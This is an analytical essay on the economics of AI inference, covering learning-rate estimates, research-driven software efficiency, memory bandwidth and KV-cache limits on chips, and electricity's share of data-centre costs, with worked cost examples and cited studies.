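The range of estimated learning rates, from 21% to 87%, is too wide to be much use as a description of AI. As Sahal's identity implies, the estimates all fit the past fall in prices equally well, but they give different forecasts. If token growth slows to threefold a year while computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold, the curve based on tokens predicts that prices will fall by 32% a year, and the curve based on computing capacity still predicts 71%.

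OpenRouter may also be a poor guide to the whole industry, since a young marketplace can grow by attracting customers from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that its token volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across its products, so this is less of a worry. A more serious problem is that falling prices caused some of the 36-fold growth, rather than resulting from it.

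Recent data do not settle the matter either. Epoch AI's newer figure for growth in computing capacity is 2.6-fold a year, down from the average of 3.3-fold. If capacity drove prices, the yearly fall in prices should have slowed from 71% to about 63%. Prices in 2026 are too noisy to reveal a change that small, since one study found a 30-fold fall over the past year and another found no fall in the first half of 2026.

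### Research as the source of experience

If running AI models worked like Wright's aircraft factory, an existing model would get cheaper as its provider produced more tokens with it. But on OpenRouter, sellers of closed models changed a list price in fewer than 5% of months. Costs may have fallen more than prices, if providers kept some of the savings as profit. Still, buyers got cheaper capability because developers released new models, so research is a more likely cause of the fall than production.

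Tadepalli uses a standard economic model of research that turns out to contain an experience curve. In this model, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The number λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β is larger if ideas get harder to find more quickly. If nobody duplicates work, λ is 1, and A^β rises by the same amount for each unit of research. Over a long period, A^β is therefore proportional to all the research done so far. If the amount of useful work per unit of computation grows as A^η, the computation needed for a given task falls as

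(cumulative research)^(−η/β)

This is Wright's law with research in place of production, and η/β in place of b.

Tadepalli estimates this exponent at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year in logarithms, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. This corresponds to a learning rate for software alone of 52% (27% to 83%), meaning that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the computation needed by that much.

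Staff numbers are only a rough measure of research, because experiments also need a lot of computing. Spending on computing has grown faster than staff numbers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that this spending is increasing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as research.

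If research is the driver, software progress depends on how long research can keep growing at this pace. At Tadepalli's growth rate, the number of researchers doubles about every ten months, and all the work done so far equals only 14 months of work at the current level. If growth continued for five more years, the model implies that software would make a given task about 100 times cheaper. If the number of researchers stayed at its present level instead, the same five years would make it only about six times cheaper, because each year's work would add less and less to the total. (Both figures assume no duplicated work and leave out cheaper chips.)

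AI systems could change this by doing the research themselves. More efficient models would do more research on the same chips, which would make the next models more efficient still. In Tadepalli's model, this loop keeps accelerating without more chips or people only if the exponent is above 1 and the share of research tasks that AI can do also grows fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability because the data are so weak. The biggest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, and the main evidence for that rate is the threefold estimate, which is based on 35 prices.

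## Memory bandwidth and chips as limits on cheaper tokens

Better models and software reduce the work that goes into an answer. The cost of the remaining work depends on how many tokens a chip can produce in an hour, which is N in the provider's cost per token, (C + Wp)/N. AI chips can do arithmetic far faster than they can fetch the numbers they need, so N often depends more on a chip's memory than on its processor.

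### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

An AI chip stores the model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor. The processor has room for only a tiny part of a large model, so it has to copy the parameters from HBM each time it needs them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can copy per second.

In the first stage, called prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process many tokens together and use each parameter thousands of times after loading it from memory once. Each parameter takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. These operations keep the processor busy, so the speed of prefill depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic.

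During prefill, the model also calculates a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The chip stores these numbers in HBM as the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire conversation again for every new token.

The chip then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. For each token, it reads the parameters and the KV cache from memory, does the arithmetic, selects the token and adds that token's keys and values to the cache. It normally can't start on the next token until it has generated this one. If the chip serves only one user, it reads the whole model to do two operations with each parameter, and the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

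Providers reduce the waiting by serving many users in the same step, because one copy of the parameters will do for all of them. The number of users is the batch size. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from a simple formula for a dense model on one chip. With the letters changed, it is

time per step = the larger of M·s/B and 2·M·u/F

where M is the number of parameters, s is the bytes per parameter, B is the memory bandwidth, u is the batch size and F is the number of operations the chip can do per second. The first expression is the time spent copying and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. The step takes as long as the larger of them because the chip can copy and calculate at once.

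The copying time doesn't depend on the number of users, u, so adding users doesn't slow generation until the arithmetic takes as long as the copying, at a batch size of s·F/(2B). Beyond that point, more users slow everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

This version of the formula leaves out the KV cache, which is reasonable only for short conversations. Each user has a different conversation, so users can't normally share a cache the way they share the parameters. If each user's cache takes k bytes, the copying time becomes (M·s + u·k)/B, which grows with the number of users.

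### A worked example

Suppose a provider pays $4 an hour, including electricity, to rent a chip with 180 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists these specifications for Nvidia's B200. The chip can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The provider uses it to run a dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each.

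The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design. This model has 80 layers, and for each token every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each. At one byte per number, the cache takes up 80 × 16 × 128 = 163,840 bytes, or about 0.16 MB, per token.

With one user and a short conversation, the chip copies 70 GB for each token. The copying takes 8.75 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth limits the user to at most 114 tokens a second. At that rate, the chip produces about 411,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $9.70 per million tokens.

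The table shows how the ideal cost changes with the number of users and the length of the context, which is all the text in the conversation so far.

| Users | Context per user | Data copied per step | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | 70 GB | 114 | $9.70 |
| 8 | 2,000 tokens | 73 GB | 110 | $1.26 |
| 64 | 2,000 tokens | 91 GB | 88 | $0.20 |
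| 335 | 2,000 tokens | 180 GB | 44 | $0.07 |
| 6 | 100,000 tokens | 168 GB | 48 | $3.90 |

Going from one user to 64 cuts the cost almost fiftyfold and slows each user down by less than a quarter. At 335 users the memory is full, but the chip still spends more time on copying than on arithmetic, so the processor never becomes the limit.

Long contexts undo most of the savings from serving many users at once. At 100,000 tokens, one user's cache takes 16 GB. The model's parameters leave 110 GB of memory free, so only six users fit, and a token costs about twenty times as much as it does with 64 users and short contexts.

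Processing the prompt (prefill) is much cheaper per token than generating output. If we count only the arithmetic on the model's parameters, the chip can process about 32,000 prompt tokens a second, at 3.5 cents per million. Generating output costs about six times as much per token with a batch of 64 users. This ratio is close to the fivefold gap between OpenAI's input and output prices, but it would be quite different with another batch size.

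AI agents normally work with long contexts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that replay 393 recorded sessions of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the tests with one large model, DeepSeek V4, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 input tokens. The sessions come from one company, but agents elsewhere also accumulate context quickly, because every file they open and every command they run adds to it. The $3.90 case is therefore a better guide to the cost of an agent's tokens than the 20-cent one.

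### What real systems lose

No real system reaches these ideal costs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the losses by fitting a similar model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth, and lost another 5 milliseconds on every step.

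With those losses, the 64-user example would cost 74 cents per million tokens instead of 20, and the long-context example would cost about $14 instead of $3.90. These figures are probably too high for a single chip, because Kimi K2.5 runs on several chips and the 30% also reflects the time they spend exchanging data.

Some of the loss comes from software and can be recovered. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes serving software that the company's AI system, Maxwell, optimised for one DeepSeek model on B200 chips. With 64 to 256 agents running, the software came within about 10% of the hardware maximum that doubleAI calculated. Its peak output was three times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program. doubleAI both ran the test and calculated the maximum, so the result needs outside confirmation. But a threefold gain is plausible if ordinary software achieves only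 30% of the bandwidth.

A provider can get this kind of gain only once. In the example, the arithmetic alone costs 3.5 cents per million tokens, and serving software can't reduce the cost below that unless the model, precision or chip changes. Perfect software could therefore cut the realistic cost of 74 cents by a factor of about 21 at most.

### Erdil's model of speed and cost

A provider that wants to serve a user faster can split the model across several chips, so that each one copies only part of the parameters. The chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time. Erdil's model calculates how far this can go. If R is the time one chip would need to copy all the parameters and L is the basic delay from the exchanges, the shortest possible time per token for a large model is roughly

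3 · L^(2/3) · R^(1/3)

For Llama 3 70B, a dense model with 16-bit weights, on Nvidia's older H100 chips, R is 42 milliseconds. A single chip with enough memory could therefore generate 24 tokens a second. Erdil puts the maximum at 234 tokens a second, on 26 chips. Beyond 26 chips, the added delay outweighs the time saved on copying.

In this formula, doubling the memory bandwidth raises the top speed by about 26%, while halving the delay between chips raises it by about 59%. Erdil concludes that these delays limit large-scale inference more than memory bandwidth does. His conclusion applies to the fastest possible service. A provider aiming for the lowest cost uses fewer chips per copy of the model and larger batches, and the delay matters much less.

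In the simple version of the model, the fastest service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil calls this unrealistic because the model ignores the limit on how much data the chips can send each other. Larger batches require sending more data, so a faster service needs smaller batches, and each user then pays for a larger share of the copying. OpenAI charges three times as much for its fastest service, which fits this trade-off, although the company may also be setting the price by what customers will pay.

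Erdil checked the model against prices and speeds from 2024. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents per million tokens. That was within a factor of two of the model's maximum speed, and the provider seemed to charge less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The model also implies that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. This fits well with Google's measurements of three of its language models, which took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

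The full model also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their experts for each token. This always saves arithmetic, but it saves copying only when there are few users, because different users' tokens need different experts. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token, the chips copy about 3% of the expert parameters for one user, 64% for 32 users and 98% for 128. A busy provider therefore has to copy nearly the whole model at every step and needs a very large batch to spread that copying over enough users. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 linked chips running Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, gets more efficient as users are added, up to about 870 at once.

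### How fast chips are improving

Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022 and the B200 about two years later. The table compares the two chips at $2 an hour for an H100, as Erdil assumes, and $4 an hour for a B200, as assumed above.

| | H100 | B200 | Growth | Growth per rental dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB | 2.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
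| 8-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 2.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Fastest operations per second | 2,000 trillion (8-bit) | 9,000 trillion (4-bit) | 4.5-fold | 2.3-fold |

The last column depends on the two assumed rents. If a B200 cost $3 an hour, each figure would be a third higher.

Engineers often worry about a "memory wall", in which processors improve faster than the memory that feeds them. Between these two chips, memory bandwidth kept up with the speed of 8-bit arithmetic. Arithmetic got ahead only because the B200 can work with 4-bit numbers. Those numbers also partly make up for the difference, because 4-bit parameters take half as long to copy as 8-bit ones. Bandwidth did fall behind with Nvidia's next product. According to Epoch AI, a rack of GB300 chips does 50% more arithmetic than a rack of GB200s and has about 50% more memory, but the same bandwidth.

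The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown slightly faster than their total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year (uncertainty range 4.0 to 4.5). Total computing capacity grew 3.4-fold a year. Part of the difference probably comes from the H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth. Both totals grew mainly because companies bought more chips, so they are weak evidence about the cost of a token.

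In tests with real models, newer chips often beat older ones by far more than expected from their specifications. On the open-weight model Qwen3.5, Quilici and colleagues found that a B300, the successor to the B200, gave 12 times as much output per dollar as an H100.

One reason may be memory capacity. In the worked example, the 70 GB model would just fit on a single H100, leaving 10 GB for caches, enough for 30 users with 2,000 tokens each. A B200 has room for 335 such users. The ideal cost per million tokens is 44 cents on the H100 and 7 cents on the B200, a sixfold difference, although the B200 offers only 1.2 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

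A sensible provider would split the model across two H100s instead. They would cost the same $4 an hour and have room for 274 users, and the ideal cost would be about 10 cents. This would remove most of the B200's advantage if the two chips could exchange data instantly. They can't, so fast links between chips are worth a lot, even though memory and arithmetic figures don't include them.

Software also affects these comparisons. Quilici and colleagues point out that developers have put little effort into making the newest models run well on Hopper, the H100's generation. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from neglect of the older chips.

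### Why some claimed gains are so large

Nvidia makes much larger claims for its latest system, Vera Rubin. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Vera Rubin's tokens cost up to 35 times less than a GB300 system's on agent workloads. Elmeleegy (2026) claims in *More Performance From Every Byte* that the system produces up to 30 times the output per dollar, although each chip has only about 3% more memory. Both articles are from Nvidia's blog, and Nvidia made the measurements that Koparkar reports.

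Such numbers can be accurate but a poor guide to the typical saving, because the gain depends on how fast the user wants the answer. In the worked example, a user who wants 110 tokens a second leaves the B200 time to copy only 73 GB per step. The parameters take up 70 GB of that, so only eight users can share the chip. An imaginary chip with twice the bandwidth and the same rent could copy 145 GB in the same time and serve 229 users, making each token 29 times cheaper. At 44 tokens a second, both chips can fill their memory, and tokens on the faster one are only about twice as cheap.

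Measured gains vary with speed in the same way. According to a SemiWiki forum summary of earlier SemiAnalysis tests, Nvidia's Blackwell racks, which hold 72 linked chips, produce between 9.7 and 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on speed. Claims of "up to" a given gain usually come from speeds at which the old system can barely do the job, and buyers who can accept slower output save much less.

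### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Researchers usually measure the world's supply of AI computing in operations per second, which leaves out memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Jason Li introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for both, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more than arithmetic speed suggests.

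In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales and found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

The 4.6-fold figure includes the purchase of more chips, so it does not measure a fall in price. But if computing also gets 30% cheaper a year, the 1.8-fold gain in agent work per unit of arithmetic implies that chips alone would make an agent's tokens about 2.5 times cheaper each year, compared with 1.4 times if only arithmetic counted. A 30% decline is doubtful for 2026, when memory was scarce and rents rose.

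The gain may also be hard to repeat. Much of the newest systems' advantage comes from linking 72 chips closely enough to act as one. Linking more would help less once a model fits comfortably and its batches are large. One year of growth is too little evidence to tell whether designers will find another improvement of the same size.

### Memory's share of the cost of a chip

Memory also accounts for most of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the components of their chips.

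| Component | Share in early 2024 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Processor | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging, which joins the processor to the memory | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 15% | 10% |

The estimates are uncertain because contract prices are private. Memory's share could have been anywhere from 42% to 62% in early 2024, and from 54% to 73% in late 2025. These ranges overlap, but their extremes assume that memory was unusually cheap while everything else was unusually expensive, or the reverse. When only the cost of memory varies, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, so the share very probably rose.

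Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Chips now carry more memory, so memory's larger share of spending doesn't necessarily mean that the price per gigabyte rose.

At the late-2025 shares, halving the cost of the processor would reduce the cost of a chip's components by only about 6%, while halving the cost of memory would reduce it by about 31%. For the hourly cost of a chip, C, to fall a long way, as Altman expects, memory has to get much cheaper. Ordinary computer memory got cheaper for decades, but HBM is harder to make because manufacturers must stack the memory chips and connect them through the layers. AI chips also already use more than 90% of the HBM produced, according to Epoch AI.

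### Smaller caches

Because HBM is expensive, developers have looked for ways to use less of it, such as designing models with smaller KV caches. In multi-head latent attention, a method from DeepSeek, the model stores a short compressed summary of each token instead of its full keys and values. Kimi K2.6 uses this method, and its cache takes about 0.035 MB per token, according to Epoch AI's figures. That is less than a quarter of the size in the worked example, although Kimi K2.6 has 14 times as many parameters as the model in that example.

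If the 70-billion-parameter model had a cache this small, 31 users with 100,000-token contexts would fit on the chip instead of six, and the ideal cost would fall from $3.90 to about 80 cents per million tokens. Working with the compressed summaries takes about four times as much arithmetic in the part of the model that uses information from earlier tokens. This adds little to the cost while memory bandwidth is the limit, but Erdil notes that with very long contexts it can make arithmetic the limit instead.

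Even with the compressed cache, long prompts remain expensive. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Output falls fortyfold when prompts are 16 times as long, partly because the arithmetic for looking back at earlier tokens grows with the square of the length. However, the estimate assumes that the chips process every prompt from the beginning, which agents can often avoid.

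### Keeping and moving caches

An agent sends almost the same text at every turn, with a little added at the end. If the provider has kept the KV cache from the previous turn, the chip only has to process the new part. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded, a provider with unlimited storage could have reused more than 95% of the input.

HBM is too small to keep every cache, so providers move some of them to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. Quilici and colleagues found that when B300 chips served 384 sessions, 91% of the text needed was already cached in HBM and another 1% in ordinary memory. When B200 chips served about half as many sessions, 73% was in HBM and nearly 20% in ordinary memory. The B300 has about 50% more HBM than the B200 but had room for almost twice as much cache, because the model's parameters take up the same space on both.

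Despite this, the B200 and B300 gave similar output per dollar over much of the range, since the B300 costs more. Ordinary memory made up for a good part of the B200's smaller HBM. This worked less well on the older H200, where heavy use of it made users wait unreasonably long.

### Using the idle processor

Generating answers uses little of a chip's processing power, and processing prompts uses little of its memory bandwidth. Chunked prefill uses more of both by processing pieces of new prompts while the chip generates answers to earlier ones. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a batch of 869 users takes about 2.2 seconds if the rack does the two steps in sequence and 1.3 seconds if it does them together. This raises throughput by two thirds at the best batch size, before real-world losses.

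Speculative decoding also uses spare computing capacity, by checking several guessed tokens each time the parameters are read from memory. Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions give a gain of about threefold for generating tokens, but only 1.6- to 2-fold for a whole request, because speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill. The two methods use the same spare capacity, so a provider that combines them gains less than the product of their separate gains.

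### Separate hardware for prompts

A provider can also give the two jobs to different groups of chips and send the KV cache from one to the other. Each group can then run at the batch size that suits it, and a long prompt doesn't interrupt other users' answers.

The measured results are mixed. In Quilici and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's best configurations all used separate groups. AMD's chips gained only slightly from separate groups at high output, did worse when users wanted fast answers, and took much longer to produce the first token. On another model, MiniMax M3, Nvidia's single servers gave more output per dollar than its large racks, partly because the software that directs requests to the right chips couldn't keep up. Quilici and colleagues expect further improvements, so these results may reflect immature software more than a limit of the method.

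### Chips with memory on the processor

Some companies avoid HBM by putting the memory on the processor itself. A Groq chip has about 230 MB of such memory, with a bandwidth of around 80 terabytes per second, according to Caballo Compute's *InferBench*. That is ten times the bandwidth of a B200 and less than a seven-hundredth of its memory. The 70 GB model in the example would need more than 300 of these chips for its weights alone, not counting users' caches.

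Groq's design therefore avoids the problem of copying parameters but has to pass results between hundreds of chips. Cerebras, another company, reduces the need for this by making one enormous processor from a whole disc of silicon. Large customers find such chips useful. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI and that Nvidia absorbed Groq's chip team in a deal worth $20 billion.

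These chips mainly offer speed, and it is less clear that they make tokens cheaper. Caballo Compute compares one Groq chip with one B200, which is a poor guide to cost when a large model needs either hundreds of Groq chips or one B200. A fair test would compare complete systems running the same model for the same number of users, with the same context length and speed.

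## Electricity as a floor under the cost of inference

Altman's claim is about the cost of inference if chips became almost free. The cost left in the formula (C + Wp)/N would then be Wp, the chip's hourly electricity bill. Electricity currently makes up only about a fourteenth of the yearly cost of a large AI data centre.

### Electricity's share today

Epoch AI estimates that an American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a large technology company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 racks, has a total cost of ownership of $8.5 billion a year. This includes running costs and a yearly charge, with interest, for everything the company buys. Each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents a year to the total, and each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents because they last longer.

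The electricity bill is simple to work out:

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours

7.1 billion × 8.34 cents = $0.59 billion

The factor of 1.14 adds cooling and other overheads, and 0.71 is the average load as a fraction of the maximum. The electricity price is an average of what industrial customers paid in 2024, weighted towards the states with the most data centres. Electricity is therefore 7% of the total.

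The share depends heavily on how long the servers last, because a shorter life raises their yearly charge. Epoch AI's standard charge of 24 cents corresponds to a life of about five years.

| Life of the servers | Total cost per year | Electricity's share | Fall in all other costs that would make electricity half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | 4.5% | 21-fold |
| About 5 years | $8.5 billion | 7.0% | 13-fold |
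| 7 years | $7 billion | 8.4% | 11-fold |

Electricity's share of the cost may be lower still in data centres that mainly serve users. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that inference servers will use only 20% of their computing capacity on average by 2030, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours. An idle server draws about 20% of its maximum power, so average power would be at most 36% of the maximum. At that load, the electricity bill in Epoch AI's model would be about half as large and make up less than 4% of the total. Smith and colleagues based the 20% utilisation figure on conversations with industry experts, and say there are hardly any measurements to check it against.

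### What it would take for electricity to dominate

In the standard case, everything except electricity costs $7.9 billion a year. The table shows what happens as that amount falls while the data centre keeps using the same energy.

| Fall in other costs | Total cost per year | Electricity's share | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion | 7% | – |
| 2-fold | $4.5 billion | 13% | 1.9-fold |
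| 5-fold | $2.2 billion | 27% | 3.9-fold |
| 13-fold | $1.2 billion | 50% | 7-fold |
| To zero | $0.6 billion | 100% | 14-fold |

If chips and buildings were free, inference would be only 14 times cheaper. The price of achieving a given test score with AI has recently fallen by about that factor every year.

Server costs could fall through lower chipmaker profits, longer chip lives and cheaper manufacturing. Suppose, for illustration, that profits make up half the price of a server and competition removes them, and that the life of a server doubles to ten years. At 8% interest, the longer life would cut the yearly charge from 24 cents per dollar of purchase price to 15. The charge would not halve because the owner would pay interest for longer, and even a server that lasted forever would cost 8 cents per dollar each year. Together, the lower profits and longer life would cut server costs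 about 3.2-fold, so manufacturing costs would have to fall another fourfold for the total reduction to reach 13-fold. The cost of buildings, substations, staff and taxes would also have to fall 13-fold, or server costs would have to fall further to compensate.

These are falls in the cost of equipment per kilowatt it draws. A chip that does more work for the same price and power leaves electricity's share of the cost unchanged, and so does better software.

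Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Their performance per watt has risen by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Together, these rates imply that chip prices per watt fall by only about 6% a year. At that rate, a 13-fold fall would take about 42 years.

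That estimate is very sensitive to the trend in performance per dollar, whose 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. At 66%, the fall would take 15 years, but at 36%, chips would become more expensive per watt and electricity's share would shrink. The two trends also cover different sets of chips, so the comparison is rough.

### Why faster progress shortens a chip's life

Rapid progress in chips makes long lives less likely. An old chip is worth running only while its tokens sell for more than the electricity they use. Suppose new chips make computing cheaper by a factor of g each year and competition passes this on to customers. A chip that at first just covers its full cost, of which a share s is electricity, is then worth running for

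ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

With s at 7%, the chip is worth running for almost 15 years if g is 1.2, 6.6 years if g is 1.5, and 2.9 years if g is 2.5. Epoch AI's index of inference performance implied a g of roughly 2.5 for agents' work over one recent year. Better software doesn't count toward g if it speeds up old and new chips equally.

A shortage of chips can lead operators to keep old ones longer, while a shortage of power can lead them to retire old chips sooner, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Smith and colleagues use an average life of five years and test a range from 4 to 5.5 years. They cite industry reports of AI servers lasting only one to three years in some uses, and other reports of servers running for more than five.

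Electricity is therefore most likely to become a large share of the cost after progress in chips slows. Owners could then keep their chips for a decade or more, and chipmakers would find it harder to charge a premium for the newest model. But better hardware would no longer be making tokens much cheaper.

### How much energy an answer uses

The electricity cost of a token is not fixed. If electricity had made up even 1% of GPT-4's original price of $37.50 per million tokens, and the energy per token had not changed, the electricity alone would still cost 37.5 cents per million tokens. A later model matched GPT-4's quality at a total price of 7 cents per million tokens, less than a fifth of that amount.

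The best measurement from a working service comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06, and idle machines and the building's overheads used about 0.02 each. At Epoch AI's electricity price, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 50,000 such prompts.

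A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. However, they calculate the median by ranking the app's models by energy per prompt and taking the one that serves the middle prompt, so moving many users to a smaller model could produce a large drop even if the answers got worse.

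Longer tasks use far more energy. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment.

| Task | Energy | Range of estimates | Electricity cost at 8.34 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 | 0.003 cents |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 | 0.04 cents |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | Not shown here | 1.3 cents |

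The chat figure is fairly well supported, since five independent estimates for ordinary chat services agree within a factor of 1.8. The reasoning figure comes almost entirely from one modelling study. The agent figure depends on analysts' calculations from their own token counts, because nobody outside the companies can measure the power a closed model uses.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated Claude Code's electricity use by scaling up an estimate for a typical ChatGPT query. Bahi's database lists the result as 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, or about 16 cents of electricity. Anthropic charged $25 for a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.8, so electricity would be less than 1% of the price.

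Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports that its writer used 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. Estimates from several methods range from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $6 to $28 at the same price. Counting each of the writer's 1,138 prompts as a chat message would have given an estimate of about 0.3 kilowatt-hours.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Solving problems with reasoning took on average 25 times as much energy per answer as chatting. The answers were about ten times as long, and each token needed more energy because long answers leave room for fewer users at once. In general, larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

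### Electricity in the 70-billion-parameter example

The earlier example used a $4-an-hour B200 chip to run a dense 70-billion-parameter model. A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts. Epoch AI estimates that such a data centre draws 2.44 watts in total at peak for each watt its chips use, including power for the rest of the server, the network and cooling. Running the chip at full power therefore takes 2.44 kilowatts, which costs 20 cents an hour, or 5% of the $4 rent.

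| Users | Context per user | Total cost per million tokens | Electricity per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | $9.70 | 50 cents |
| 64 | 2,000 tokens | 20 cents | 1 cent |
| 335 | 2,000 tokens | 7 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 6 | 100,000 tokens | $3.90 | 20 cents |

The electricity cost varies more than a hundredfold between these cases, although the chip, the model and the electricity price are the same. Filling the batch spreads the chip's power over more tokens, just as it spreads the rent.

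With 64 users, the chip itself uses 0.18 joules per token in this ideal calculation. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 0.22 joules for Llama 3.3 70B. Real systems use more energy, and with the losses Epoch AI measured on another model, the electricity would cost 3.7 cents per million tokens instead of one cent.

An independent estimate falls between the two. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimate that a typical query to Llama 3.1 70B uses 0.09 watt-hours on H100 chips, including cooling and the rest of the server. For a 300-token answer, this comes to about 2.5 cents of electricity per million tokens.

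The example's figures are probably too high because they are based on full power. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes tests on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in which power limits between 400 and 600 watts did not slow a reasoning workload, but a limit of 300 watts slowed it sharply. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for memory can often run on less power without slowing down.

### How quickly energy use is falling

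Better chips lower the energy per token at a moderate pace. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles about every two years. The gain from the H100 to the B200 was somewhat less than a doubling, with 1.6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt and 1.7 times as much memory bandwidth per watt. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the B200 typically used 35% less energy per token at the same response speed, or about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. The results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The B200 tended to use more energy than the H100 when users wanted very fast answers and several H100s could share the work.

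Memory affects energy use as well as speed. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that the H200, which has larger and faster memory than the H100, used 16 to 39 percent less energy per token in tests on small models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Lower precision can also save a lot of energy, but only under some conditions. For models of about 65 billion parameters on an H100, *Position* (2026) cites measurements of 3.5 joules per token with 16-bit numbers and 1.2 joules with 4-bit numbers. It projects 0.35 joules for 4-bit numbers combined with a compressed KV cache and larger batches, but nobody has measured that combination. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models typically used 30% more energy than 16-bit ones with batches of 8 to 16 users, because converting the numbers takes extra work. With more than 64 users, the 8-bit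 models used about 11% less.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tried to measure progress in models and chips together by dividing the share of questions a model answers successfully by the power its chip draws. They studied models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation, with at most 20 billion parameters in use per token.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
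|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Apple M4 Max |
| Questions answered successfully | 23% | 71% |
| Gain in intelligence per watt | – | 5.3-fold |

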